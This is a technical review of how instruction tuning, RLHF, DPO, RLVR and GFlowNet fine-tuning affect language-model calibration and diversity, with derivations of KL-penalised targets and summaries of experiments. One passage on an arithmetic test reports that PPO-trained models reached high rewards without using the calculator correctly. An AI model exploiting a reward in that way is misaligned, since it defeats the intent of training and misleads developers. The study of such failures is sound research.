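Cox and colleagues conclude that post-training may make a model overfit to the exact wording of a question. To support this, they separate the variance caused by changing the wording from the variance caused by resampling with the same wording. With two paraphrases and six samples from each, wording accounted for 38.0% of the chat model's variance on TriviaQA and 34.0% of the base model's. On Natural Questions, the shares were 32.1% and 25.5%. If wording had no effect, its share would be about 16.7%, so the base model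 was also sensitive to wording, but less than the chat model. With six paraphrases, the difference between the models shrank to about one percentage point on both datasets.

Cox and colleagues describe these results as calibration, but AUROC does not measure whether the chat model was overconfident. The lower values suggest that its confidence became less informative about which answers are right, a problem that rescaling the confidences could not fix. Some of the drop may come from how uncertainty was measured. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes answers less varied. If a chat model's 12 answers agree completely on many questions, those questions tie for the lowest uncertainty, and AUROC cannot reflect any remaining differences in their underlying probabilities.

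### Cases where tuning helps

Tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and instruct models on 500 examples from MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant. Each model had to name the type of request without solved examples in the prompt, and its confidence was calculated from the probabilities of the text it wrote. Five of the instruct models had a higher ECE than their base models, and three had a lower one. ECE dropped from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B, roughly halved for Qwen2.5-7B, and also dropped for Llama-3.1-8B.

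All three of these base models were poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.173 to 0.396, while no base model in the MMLU comparison above was much over 0.10. A base model that has to sort requests without examples may not recognise the task, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow such prompts. This explanation fits the finding by Kadavath and colleagues that solved examples improve a base model's calibration. If it is right, the measured loss of calibration from tuning depends on how well the test suits the base model.

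Training can also worsen calibration that is already poor. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECEs above 0.3 for all the starting models it tested on math benchmarks, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then made them more overconfident.

### Is RLHF or instruction tuning to blame?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that instruction tuning harmed calibration and that RLHF added little further harm. They started from LLaMA-7B, an early open base model from Meta, and measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering multiple-choice MMLU questions with five solved examples. Changes in calibration on the multiple-choice questions generally also appeared in ordinary text prediction.

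The researchers compared two instruction-tuning datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant has conversations written by volunteers, from which the researchers took 11,000 pairs. They cut the datasets to the same size and trained for three passes over the data. Alpaca harmed calibration more. The researchers suspect that its responses are too alike, because they formed tight clusters in a plot of their meanings, while the OpenAssistant responses were spread more evenly. After one pass over OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes reversed this. Training only a small LoRA adapter did less harm than changing all the weights, and calibration error grew by only about 0.001 with more passes.

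Zhu and colleagues tested RLHF by applying PPO to the model they had already tuned on Alpaca. ECE did not rise significantly, nor did it worsen over three passes. They cautiously infer that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned. Their own results suggest two reasons why the effect may have been so small. They used LoRA for the PPO stage to save computing power, and they had found that LoRA limits damage to calibration. They also started from the Alpaca model, which was already the worst calibrated of their instruction-tuned models. The preferences came from GPT-4's rankings of responses by three language models, not from new human feedback.

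Other researchers attribute more of the harm to the stages after SFT. The Mistral-7B models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were better calibrated after SFT than after DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT promotes calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning with PPO or the related GRPO degrade it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed a Mistral model line and the Tülu 3 line through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and found that DPO and RLVR multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. That count is not an ECE, but it also suggests that the later stages harm calibration. *BaseCal* (2026), reviewing earlier work, attributes overconfidence to both instruction tuning and RLHF. Differences in setup could explain much of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues made repeated passes over a small set of similar examples, whereas the SFT stage of Tülu 3 used a curated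 mix of 940,000. Zhu and colleagues expected larger and more varied data to do less harm. Their reinforcement learning changed only a small adapter. They also measured next-token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among sampled answers and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* measured stated confidence. Quite possibly, careless SFT harms calibration, careful SFT mostly preserves it, and strong preference training harms it in either case.

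### Weaknesses of the comparisons

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 plots and the main comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues both used MMLU, as did *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), which found several post-trained models consistently overconfident. Confidence is easy to measure on these tests, but the results may not be typical of a chat model. Developers train these models to reply in sentences that often begin with words like "Certainly", and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the first token's probabilities can disagree with the answer the model goes on to write. A large ECE on option letters may therefore overstate or understate the error in free-form answers. This makes the sampled-answer results from Nakkiran and colleagues and Tian and colleagues important, because they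 also found damage to calibration where the model had no list of options.

Another weakness is that a base model and its finished assistant are usually several training stages apart. The difference between the increases for Gemma 3 4B (0.36) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.05) could come from preference data, the amount of reinforcement learning, model size or something else. The table supports the claim that current post-training usually worsens calibration on MMLU, but it gives no reliable estimate of RLHF's own effect. Experiments that change one stage at a time are more informative, but there are fewer of them, and most use models with at most 8 billion parameters.

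Outside researchers can't compare the calibration of the most capable closed models before and after tuning. Companies seldom offer the base versions, and Tian and colleagues had to estimate confidence from repeated samples because many of the RLHF models they tested did not expose token probabilities. Developers could publish the numbers themselves, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that they stopped doing so after GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 for ownership bias on MMLU and found that its ECE was 0.08 to 0.11 higher when the answer was in the assistant's message. Both conditions used the same tuned model, so the difference doesn't show how much calibration GPT-5.2 lost in training.

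## Is the loss caused by the RLHF objective or by how it is optimised?

RLHF could damage calibration in two ways. The distribution that scores best under its objective might be miscalibrated, or training might fail to reach that distribution and produce one that is less well calibrated. Better optimisation of the same objective can fix only the second problem.

### The optimum of RLHF

Let $p_0$ be the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. RLHF maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. Because $r(x) = \beta\log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, this quantity can be written with a single logarithm:

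$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

The values of $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a probability distribution $p^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*), \qquad p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues proved the link between RLHF and reverse KL this way. If the model cannot represent $p^*$, the optimum is the distribution it can represent with the smallest reverse KL to $p^*$.

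When we compare two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3 on many questions, and A is right on 70% of them, so the model is calibrated. Suppose also that people prefer the way A sounds, which makes its reward higher by 1, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. This multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 0.945. The reward reflects only how the answers sound, and A is still right on only 70% of the questions. If people instead prefer the sound of B by the same margin, A drops to 0.24 and B rises to 0.76, although B is right on only 30% of the questions. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$.

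| $\beta$ | Probability of A if the reward favours A | Probability of A if the reward favours B | How often A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.586 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.462 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.240 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.0001 | 70% |

The error is in the target distribution $p^*$, so PPO, DPO, a GFlowNet objective or any other method that reaches $p^*$ exactly will reproduce it. A higher temperature could reduce the overconfidence in A, but it could not restore the ranking once B has overtaken A.

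Real settings can be far more extreme. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe two answers that are equally likely under the starting model but differ in reward by 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a common setting, the target makes the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times more likely.

### RLHF as Bayesian updating

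*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for $p^*$ as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $p^*$ is the posterior. On this interpretation, RLHF performs variational inference. The posterior is hard to sample from, so RLHF approximates it with the closest distribution the model can represent.

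"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that RLHF works because of the KL penalty rather than reward maximisation. Without the penalty, even a perfect reward and complete exploration would lead to a model that produces only the highest-scoring text. With it, the model keeps much of its fluency and variety. Methods that match an explicit target distribution without maximising a reward get comparable results. If this argument is right, there is little difference between RLHF and distribution matching.

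The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a target from approximating it, and either step can fail without the other. Rejection sampling, for example, can sample from some of these posteriors without training, by drawing texts from the starting model and discarding unacceptable ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention well-calibrated uncertainty as one reason to care about the whole distribution, but they do not show that the posterior is calibrated. They also admit that their view offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$.

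### When is the target calibrated?

A Bayesian update preserves calibration if it gives the evidence the right weight. Suppose a reviewer picks the right answer 88.1% of the time, whichever answer that is, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the base model's. Among the questions where the base model gives A 0.7 and the reviewer picks A, the share on which A is right is

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.881}{0.7\times 0.881 + 0.3\times 0.119} = 0.945.$$

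Where the reviewer picks B, A is right 24% of the time. These are the same probabilities as in the worked example, so the target at $\beta = 0.5$ is perfectly calibrated if the reward is higher by 1 for the answer the reviewer picked. A is still right on 70% of all questions, but the reviewer's picks divide them into an easier group and a harder one.

In general, the target is calibrated for two answers if

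$$\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta} = \log\frac{P(e \mid A \text{ is right})}{P(e \mid B \text{ is right})},$$

where $e$ is the evidence behind the reward, and the probabilities on the right describe questions on which the base model had the same confidence. This condition determines $\beta$. For a reviewer who is right only 60% of the time, the right-hand side is $\pm 0.405$, so a reward gap of 1 calls for a $\beta$ of about 2.5. If a developer used 0.5 instead, the target would give A 0.945 on questions where it is right 78% of the time, and 0.24 on questions where it is right 61% of the time.

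Preference rewards usually fail this condition. Under the standard model of preferences, a reward gap of 1 means that a person prefers the higher-reward answer with probability 0.731. Suppose people judge only by truth and prefer the right answer 73.1% of the time. One person's preference would then justify a $\beta$ of 1. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would count that preference as two independent opinions, and setting it to 0.001 would count it as a thousand. Real preferences also depend on tone and presentation, for which no value of $\beta$ is right. If a reviewer relies on facts the base model has already taken into account, the update also counts those facts twice.

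Some rewards leave calibration alone because they do not depend on which answer a text gives. If an answer $m$ has many wordings, its total probability under the target is

$$p^*(m) \propto p_0(m)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\bigl[e^{r(x)/\beta} \mid x \text{ expresses } m\bigr].$$

The average on the right cancels if it is the same for every answer. For example, a filter that removes swearing preserves semantic calibration if swearing is equally common in the texts that express each answer, though the probabilities of individual tokens may still change. RLHF should therefore harm semantic calibration less when it rewards politeness equally in all answers than when it rewards particular claims.

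### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, also blame the target, but they judge it by whether the model gives each response in proportion to how many people prefer it. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, a model that maximises reward without a penalty always gives the first. The KL penalty prevents this but introduces another bias, because the target multiplies people's preferences by the starting model's probabilities. For example, if the starting model gives the first response a probability of 0.9, the target at $\beta = 1$ gives it 0.904 instead of 0.51.

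In extreme cases the target gives almost no weight to the minority's preferences, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They prove that the bias remains even if the reward represents human preferences perfectly, and that replacing KL with another measure from the same family (the f-divergences) does not remove it. Stopping training early cannot fully remove it either, because the target itself is biased. After standard RLHF, the KL divergence between the tuned model and the preferences implied by the reward model was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta.

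Their standard suits questions of taste, but it could harm calibration on questions of fact. They propose a penalty that removes the base model from the target. In the worked example, a reward gap of 1 in favour of B would then always give B a probability of 0.731, whatever probability the base model had assigned to it. The base model's influence, which they call a bias, is the prior that a Bayesian update needs. A calibrated base model's probabilities contain information about the truth, and without them that information would have to come from people's preferences.

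### When training falls short of the target

Rewards for verifiably right answers seem to avoid these problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the 1-or-0 rewards used in RLVR. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with all wrong outputs removed and the relative probabilities of the right ones unchanged. On a question with one right answer, the filtered model gives that answer a probability of 1, so it is calibrated, but only because the checker was used to remove every wrong answer.

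A trained model must answer without the checker, and it often cannot tell when its usual answer is wrong. Suppose 100 training questions look alike to the model, and A is right on 70 of them and B on the other 30. The model has to give A the same probability on all of them. If it keeps A at 0.7, its sampled answers will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas if it always answers A, it will be right 70% of the time. Maximising the reward therefore favours overconfidence. The average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so with a KL penalty for moving away from the original 0.7, the best probability for A is 0.84 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.9999 at $\beta = 0.05$.

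The direction of the KL divergence makes a large difference here. RLHF and RLVR with the usual penalty minimise the average reverse KL to the 100 separate targets, which gives the probabilities just described. Minimising the average forward KL to the same targets gives A a probability of 0.73 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.70 at $\beta = 0.05$. With a small $\beta$, forward KL amounts to log loss on the right answers, which is a proper scoring rule. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect some distribution-matching methods to preserve calibration better than reinforcement learning, but it applies only when the method uses forward KL and the target contains the right answers.

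*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising forward KL to the filtered model means maximising the average logarithm of the probability of success, and that ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to this. Both objectives push the model in the same direction on a single question, but the logarithm gives more weight to questions the model usually gets wrong. In the example, those are the 30 questions on which B is right, and the extra weight keeps A at 0.7.

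The same weakness can reduce variety among right outputs. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them right. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered model's proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With a small enough $\beta$ (below about 0.06 for his numbers), the second model scores higher under the objective. This trade-off arises only when a model cannot represent the target exactly, and such a model will tend to concentrate on a few reliable outputs as $\beta$ falls. Using the filtered model itself as a reverse-KL target does not help, because the divergence is infinite for any model that gives a wrong output even a tiny probability.

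GX-Chen and colleagues warn against blaming reverse KL in general, because it favours a single peak only when the model is too simple to match the target, as when a bell curve has to fit a distribution with two peaks. They think language models are flexible enough to match the target, while Dymetman thinks the fit is usually imperfect in practice. Both can be right, because a language model can represent almost any distribution over the answers to one question, but it uses the same weights for all questions and cannot distinguish questions by facts it has not learned.

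### Noise and missing answers

Training also adds error because it relies on samples. If an answer has a probability of 0.001 and the model generates 16 responses to a question, the answer has only a 1.6% chance of appearing. Its reward cannot directly raise its probability unless it appears, so an answer included in the target may never be sampled during training.

Noise in training can make a model's answers less varied even if the reward favours none of them. Huang, Yan and colleagues study a model that repeatedly trains on its own responses, all given the same reward. On average, a small update leaves every probability unchanged. But the model's expected entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, falls under a condition on how entropy changes during each update. This also holds if every response gets a reward of −1, which one might expect to push the model away from its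 most common answers.

The process resembles genetic drift, in which chance alone can make a gene variant disappear from a small population. Suppose a model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, draws ten answers and adopts their proportions as its new probabilities. If it draws six As and four Bs, it starts the next round at 0.6 and 0.4. After many rounds, one answer ends up at 1 and the other at 0. This makes the model overconfident. If a calibrated model starts at 0.7 for A on many questions and drifts independently on each, it will end up certain of A on 70% of them and certain of B on the rest, but it will be right on only 58%. Real training uses much smaller steps, so the drift is slower.

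Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify another source of collapse, which acts even without noise. They analyse a simple model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes and adjusts one score for each. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then training without a penalty changes the odds at the rate

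$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The more likely of two equally good answers gets a larger push because the model produces it more often. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the model gives two right answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers are 0.2 above it. The difference between their pushes is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, which moves the odds towards the first answer. The push weakens as wrong answers become rarer, because the reward for a right answer is then barely above average.

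Sinha and colleagues' result appears to conflict with one from Huang, Yan and colleagues, who show that an ideal update under binary rewards leaves the relative probabilities of right answers unchanged, but the two results describe different updates. The ideal update finds the best new distribution near the current one and multiplies the probabilities of all right answers by the same factor. Sinha and colleagues follow the gradient of the scores, which changes a likely answer's score faster than an unlikely one's. Their update is closer to how developers train a network, but a real language model does not have a separate score for every possible answer.

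### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

The sources disagree about this partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the starting model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum derived above, and the model therefore cannot collapse onto one output. This is correct, but a probability of $10^{-43}$ is enough to meet that condition. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, and by that standard a KL penalty with a small $\beta$ often fails. Their standard is more useful for calibration, since a confidence of 0.99998 is as misleading as a confidence of 1 when the answer is right 70% of the time.

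Sinha and colleagues claim at one point that collapse happens regardless of KL regularisation, but their equation describes an objective with no KL penalty. With the penalty, the optimum is $p^*$, which need not be collapsed. They later claim only that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning, which is compatible with the other results.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that both the objective's target distribution and the optimisation matter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random starts, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which the base model was more likely to produce. Because the rewards were equal, the target kept the base model's relative probabilities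 at every $\beta$, so all the runs would have had the same mix of 1s and 2s if they had reached their targets. The target explains why training did nothing to favour the less likely number, but not why the runs ended with different mixes.

The weakness of the penalty probably explains much of the rest. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks, the objective gives almost the same value to all distributions that are always right. If the base model finds two right answers equally likely, dropping one of them adds a penalty of only $\beta\log 2$, or 0.0007 at $\beta = 0.001$, while the reward for being right is 1. The optimum still includes both answers, but such a small penalty does little to counter noise or the advantage of the more common answer. When GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards so that the target gave both numbers equal probability, many runs produced a nearly even mix.

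Increasing $\beta$ can stop the model from improving. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on a set of competition math problems peaked, then continued training with a penalty for moving away from that best version. With $\beta$ at 0.1 or below, the score still fell after a brief improvement. With $\beta$ at 1, it stopped falling but also stopped improving. After 100 steps, a larger $\beta$ had greatly reduced the reverse KL from the best version but had reduced the forward KL much less, so the model still gave too little probability to some responses that were likely under the best version. *ARMOR* measured accuracy and divergence, so it shows that the penalty failed to preserve the distribution, but not how much calibration the model lost.

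Some training runs do not optimise the penalised objective. DAPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, has no KL penalty, so with binary rewards its objective does not distinguish a model that keeps every right output from one that repeats a single right output. Other methods include a penalty but implement it in a way that changes its effect. Developers have to estimate the KL divergence from samples because they cannot sum over all possible texts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. One common estimate has no effect on average when added directly to the loss, but works correctly when subtracted from the reward. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training was stable with the estimate in the reward and often unstable with it in the loss.

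GRPO, the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, adds a different estimate to the loss. Its gradient is also wrong for reverse KL, though training was stable in the tests by Shah and colleagues. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have been estimating forward KL by accident. A forward-KL penalty leads to another target,

$$p(x) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(x)}{\Lambda - r(x)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example, this target gives A 0.89 if the reward favours A and 0.29 if it favours B, compared with 0.945 and 0.24 before. The distortion is smaller, but A is still right 70% of the time in both cases. Penalising forward KL from the starting model is also different from minimising forward KL to a target, so it does not bring the benefit of log loss described above.

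A model can also collapse without becoming miscalibrated. If it can prove a theorem in ten ways and training leaves it with one, its outputs are less varied, but the probability it assigns to the theorem being true may be unchanged. Calibration worsens when training moves probability between answers with different meanings and accuracy does not change to match.

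## What does GFlowNet fine-tuning do to a model's probabilities?

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Researchers first used GFlowNets for scientific discovery, where a varied set of promising candidates is more useful than many copies of the best one. In language-model fine-tuning, the output is a text $y$ and the reward $R(y)$ is any computable positive score. If a question has three possible answers with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a GFlowNet should give them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, whereas a model that maximises reward should always give the first answer.

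### Trajectory balance

Most of the work on reasoning models described below trains GFlowNets with the trajectory balance loss,

$$\bigl(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes the whole text $y$, and $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts. In the example, $Z$ is 10. The quantity inside the brackets, the residual, is the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the target probability. Suppose the model currently gives the three answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

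| Reward | Target | Model | Residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.48 |

The first answer is too likely, so a training step on it lowers its probability. The other two each have half the probability they should have, so a step on either one raises that answer's probability. If the residual is zero for every text, $\pi(y) = R(y)/Z$, the target.

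Summing the rewards of all possible texts is infeasible, so $Z$ has to be learned or estimated. One method trains a small extra network to predict $\log Z$ from the prompt. Another estimates $\log Z$ by sampling several responses to the same prompt and averaging $\log R(y) - \log \pi(y)$. In the example, this average is 2.21 if the model generates the samples itself, while the true value is $\log 10$, or 2.30. The difference of 0.09 is the reverse KL from the model to its target, so the estimate becomes exact when the model reaches the target.

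*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a different version, subtrajectory balance, which removes $Z$ from the loss. It treats every beginning of a text as a complete text with its own reward, because the model could have stopped there. The loss then compares pairs of these beginnings. For example, if "It rained" has a reward of 2 and "It rained hard" has a reward of 1, the model should produce the first twice as often as the second. If, after writing "It rained", the model stops with probability 0.5, it should add "hard" and then stop with a combined probability of 0.25. If that combined probability is actually 0.2, the residual is $\log(0.2/0.25)$, or about −0.22. A text of $n$ tokens provides $n(n+1)/2$ of these comparisons, so the loss can show which part of the text has the wrong probability.

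### Training on other models' samples

Ordinary policy gradients, which PPO and similar methods use, average over the model's own outputs, so samples from another model or an earlier version require a correction. Trajectory balance can use samples from any source that gives every text some chance of appearing. The perfect solution stays the same because the loss can be zero for every text at once. Hu and colleagues combined samples from the current model, the same model at a different temperature, and a replay buffer of earlier texts. A right answer that the current model almost never produces can still contribute to training if it is in the buffer.

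When the model trains on its own samples, trajectory balance is close to RLHF. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) explain in *f-Trajectory Balance* that half the squared residual in this case has the same average gradient as the reverse KL to the target. If $R(y)$ is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, minimizing that KL is equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty.

Trajectory balance also causes overconfidence on questions that look alike to the model, as in the earlier example where A is right on 70 of 100 questions and B on 30. The squared loss is smallest when the model fits the average reward of each answer, which gives A the same inflated probability that reverse KL does. With $\log Z$ estimated from the batch, sampling from another source does not change that probability unless the source favours the answers that are right on particular questions. Samples from other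 models can help a GFlowNet find missing answers, but they do not help it distinguish between questions that look alike.

Changing the loss could help more. Fawkes and Hartford show that other functions of the residual correspond to other divergences. Their formula for forward KL replaces half the squared residual, $\Delta^2/2$, with $\Delta + e^{-\Delta} - 1$. The loss for a residual of −3, which means the model produces a text far too rarely, then rises from 4.5 to 16.1, while the loss for a residual of 3 falls from 4.5 to 2.05. With the correct $Z$ for each question and samples from the model itself, this loss has the gradient of forward KL, which kept A close to 0.7 in the look-alike example. They report that losses of this kind produced language models with higher entropy, meaning that their outputs were more spread out, but this does not necessarily make the models better calibrated.

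### The random-number experiment

A small test by Hu and colleagues is the clearest demonstration that GFlowNet training can change a model's probabilities as intended. They asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The model strongly favoured some numbers. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 3.37, about the same as if it chose evenly among three or four numbers. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the divergence to $9.75 \times 10^{-5}$.

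The remaining divergence may be just sampling noise. Hu and colleagues plotted 512,000 generated numbers. In a sample of that size, a perfectly uniform generator with 101 possible outputs would show an average divergence of about $100/(2 \times 512{,}000)$, or $9.8 \times 10^{-5}$. If they calculated the divergence from these samples, they could not have distinguished the tuned model from a perfectly uniform generator by this measure.

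After PPO training, the same model produced mostly valid numbers, but their distribution stayed highly skewed. This is weak evidence against PPO, because every valid number earned the same reward, so nothing in the reward favoured making them equally common. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the expected gradient is zero in this case. A KL-penalised objective could have targeted the uniform distribution if the reward had been higher for numbers the starting model rarely chose. GX-Chen and colleagues made a similar correction in their test with the numbers 1 and 2.

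Hu and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on uniformly drawn numbers would also have worked, so the experiment shows that a GFlowNet can reach a simple target without showing that other methods cannot. The experiment comes unusually close to a test of calibration because the target was the true distribution of the numbers the prompt described. For most questions, developers do not know the true probabilities, so they cannot write them into the reward.

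### Sampling sentences and reasoning

For longer texts, Hu and colleagues used the language model's own probabilities as the reward. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to write the sentence that follows a prompt. The reward was the original model's probability for the sentence, raised to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. With the same number of samples, the tuned model found sentences with higher probability than diverse beam search, a method designed to find varied continuations. With five times as many beams, diverse beam search found sentences about as likely as the tuned model's, but less varied.

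This target is sharper than the base model by design. If the base model gives two sentences probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the target at $T = 0.5$ gives them 0.845 and 0.155. If the sentences are answers to a question and the base model's probabilities are calibrated, a GFlowNet that matches this target perfectly will be overconfident. At $T = 1$ the target is the base model, so matching it would preserve calibration exactly, but there would be nothing to train.

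In another task, a model had to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GFlowNet fine-tuning produced sentences more similar to the originals than supervised fine-tuning did. On BERTScore, which compares meanings, the GFlowNet scored 0.184 and supervised fine-tuning scored 0.094.

Hu and colleagues then applied the method to reasoning, treating a chain of thought as a hidden step between a question and its answer. They trained the model to sample each chain with a probability proportional to how likely the original model is to write that chain followed by the right answer. For a new question, the fine-tuned model samples several chains, and the original model samples an answer from each.

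The test used movie-review sentences that the model had to label as objective or subjective. The GFlowNet generated 10 short reasons for each sentence, each leading to an answer, and the most common answer became the prediction. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of labelled examples used in training. The original model got 51.7% without any examples.

| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
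|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| SFT | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then SFT | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

The GFlowNet was clearly better with 10 or 20 examples, but its advantage over SFT disappeared with 50. The 10.9-point improvement over SFT that Hu and colleagues highlight comes from the combined method with 10 examples. This test had no PPO baseline. The share of the 10 answers that agreed with the prediction could have served as the model's confidence, but Hu and colleagues report only the accuracy of the vote.

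The arithmetic test did include PPO. The model had to solve addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Training problems had three or four numbers, and some test problems had five.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| SFT | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
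| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found sequences that received high rewards but did not use the calculator correctly. The rewards came from the original language model, which could not reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad. Hu and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution made the GFlowNet less vulnerable to such errors. Part of the GFlowNet's advantage may have come from the data, because the researchers started the replay buffer with 50 worked solutions. A GFlowNet can learn directly from these, while PPO learns from its own attempts.

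These gains in accuracy don't show that the model's confidence became more reliable. Hu and colleagues suggest using multiple samples from a GFlowNet to estimate uncertainty, but acknowledge as a limitation that the method doesn't address miscalibration, because it improves inference without improving the model's knowledge.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Later papers applied trajectory balance to reinforcement learning for language models. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) used it to speed up training. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) was designed to help reasoning models keep several ways of solving a problem. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplified FlowRL to make it stable in larger models. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced PACED-RL, which uses the learned $Z$ to choose training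 questions. The table gives one main result for each method.

| Method | Target | Test and baseline | Result | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony | Starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ | Reddit summaries, PPO | 0.86 win rate | 0.86 |
| FlowRL | The same, with rewards rescaled within each group of responses | Six math benchmarks, GRPO | 35.6% accuracy | 32.5% |
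| GFlowRL | Starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ | The same six benchmarks, GRPO | 40.9% accuracy | 32.5% |
| PACED-RL | Previous version of the model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ | Five math benchmarks, GRPO | 40.1% accuracy | 37.2% |

Bartoldson and colleagues used several processors to generate responses continuously with slightly outdated copies of the model, while another processor trained the current version. On GSM8K, this was nearly 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy. On the summarisation task in the table, their model and the PPO model had the same win rate and had moved almost equally far from the starting model, as measured by perplexity (1.13 and 1.14). One would expect this from two methods with the same target.

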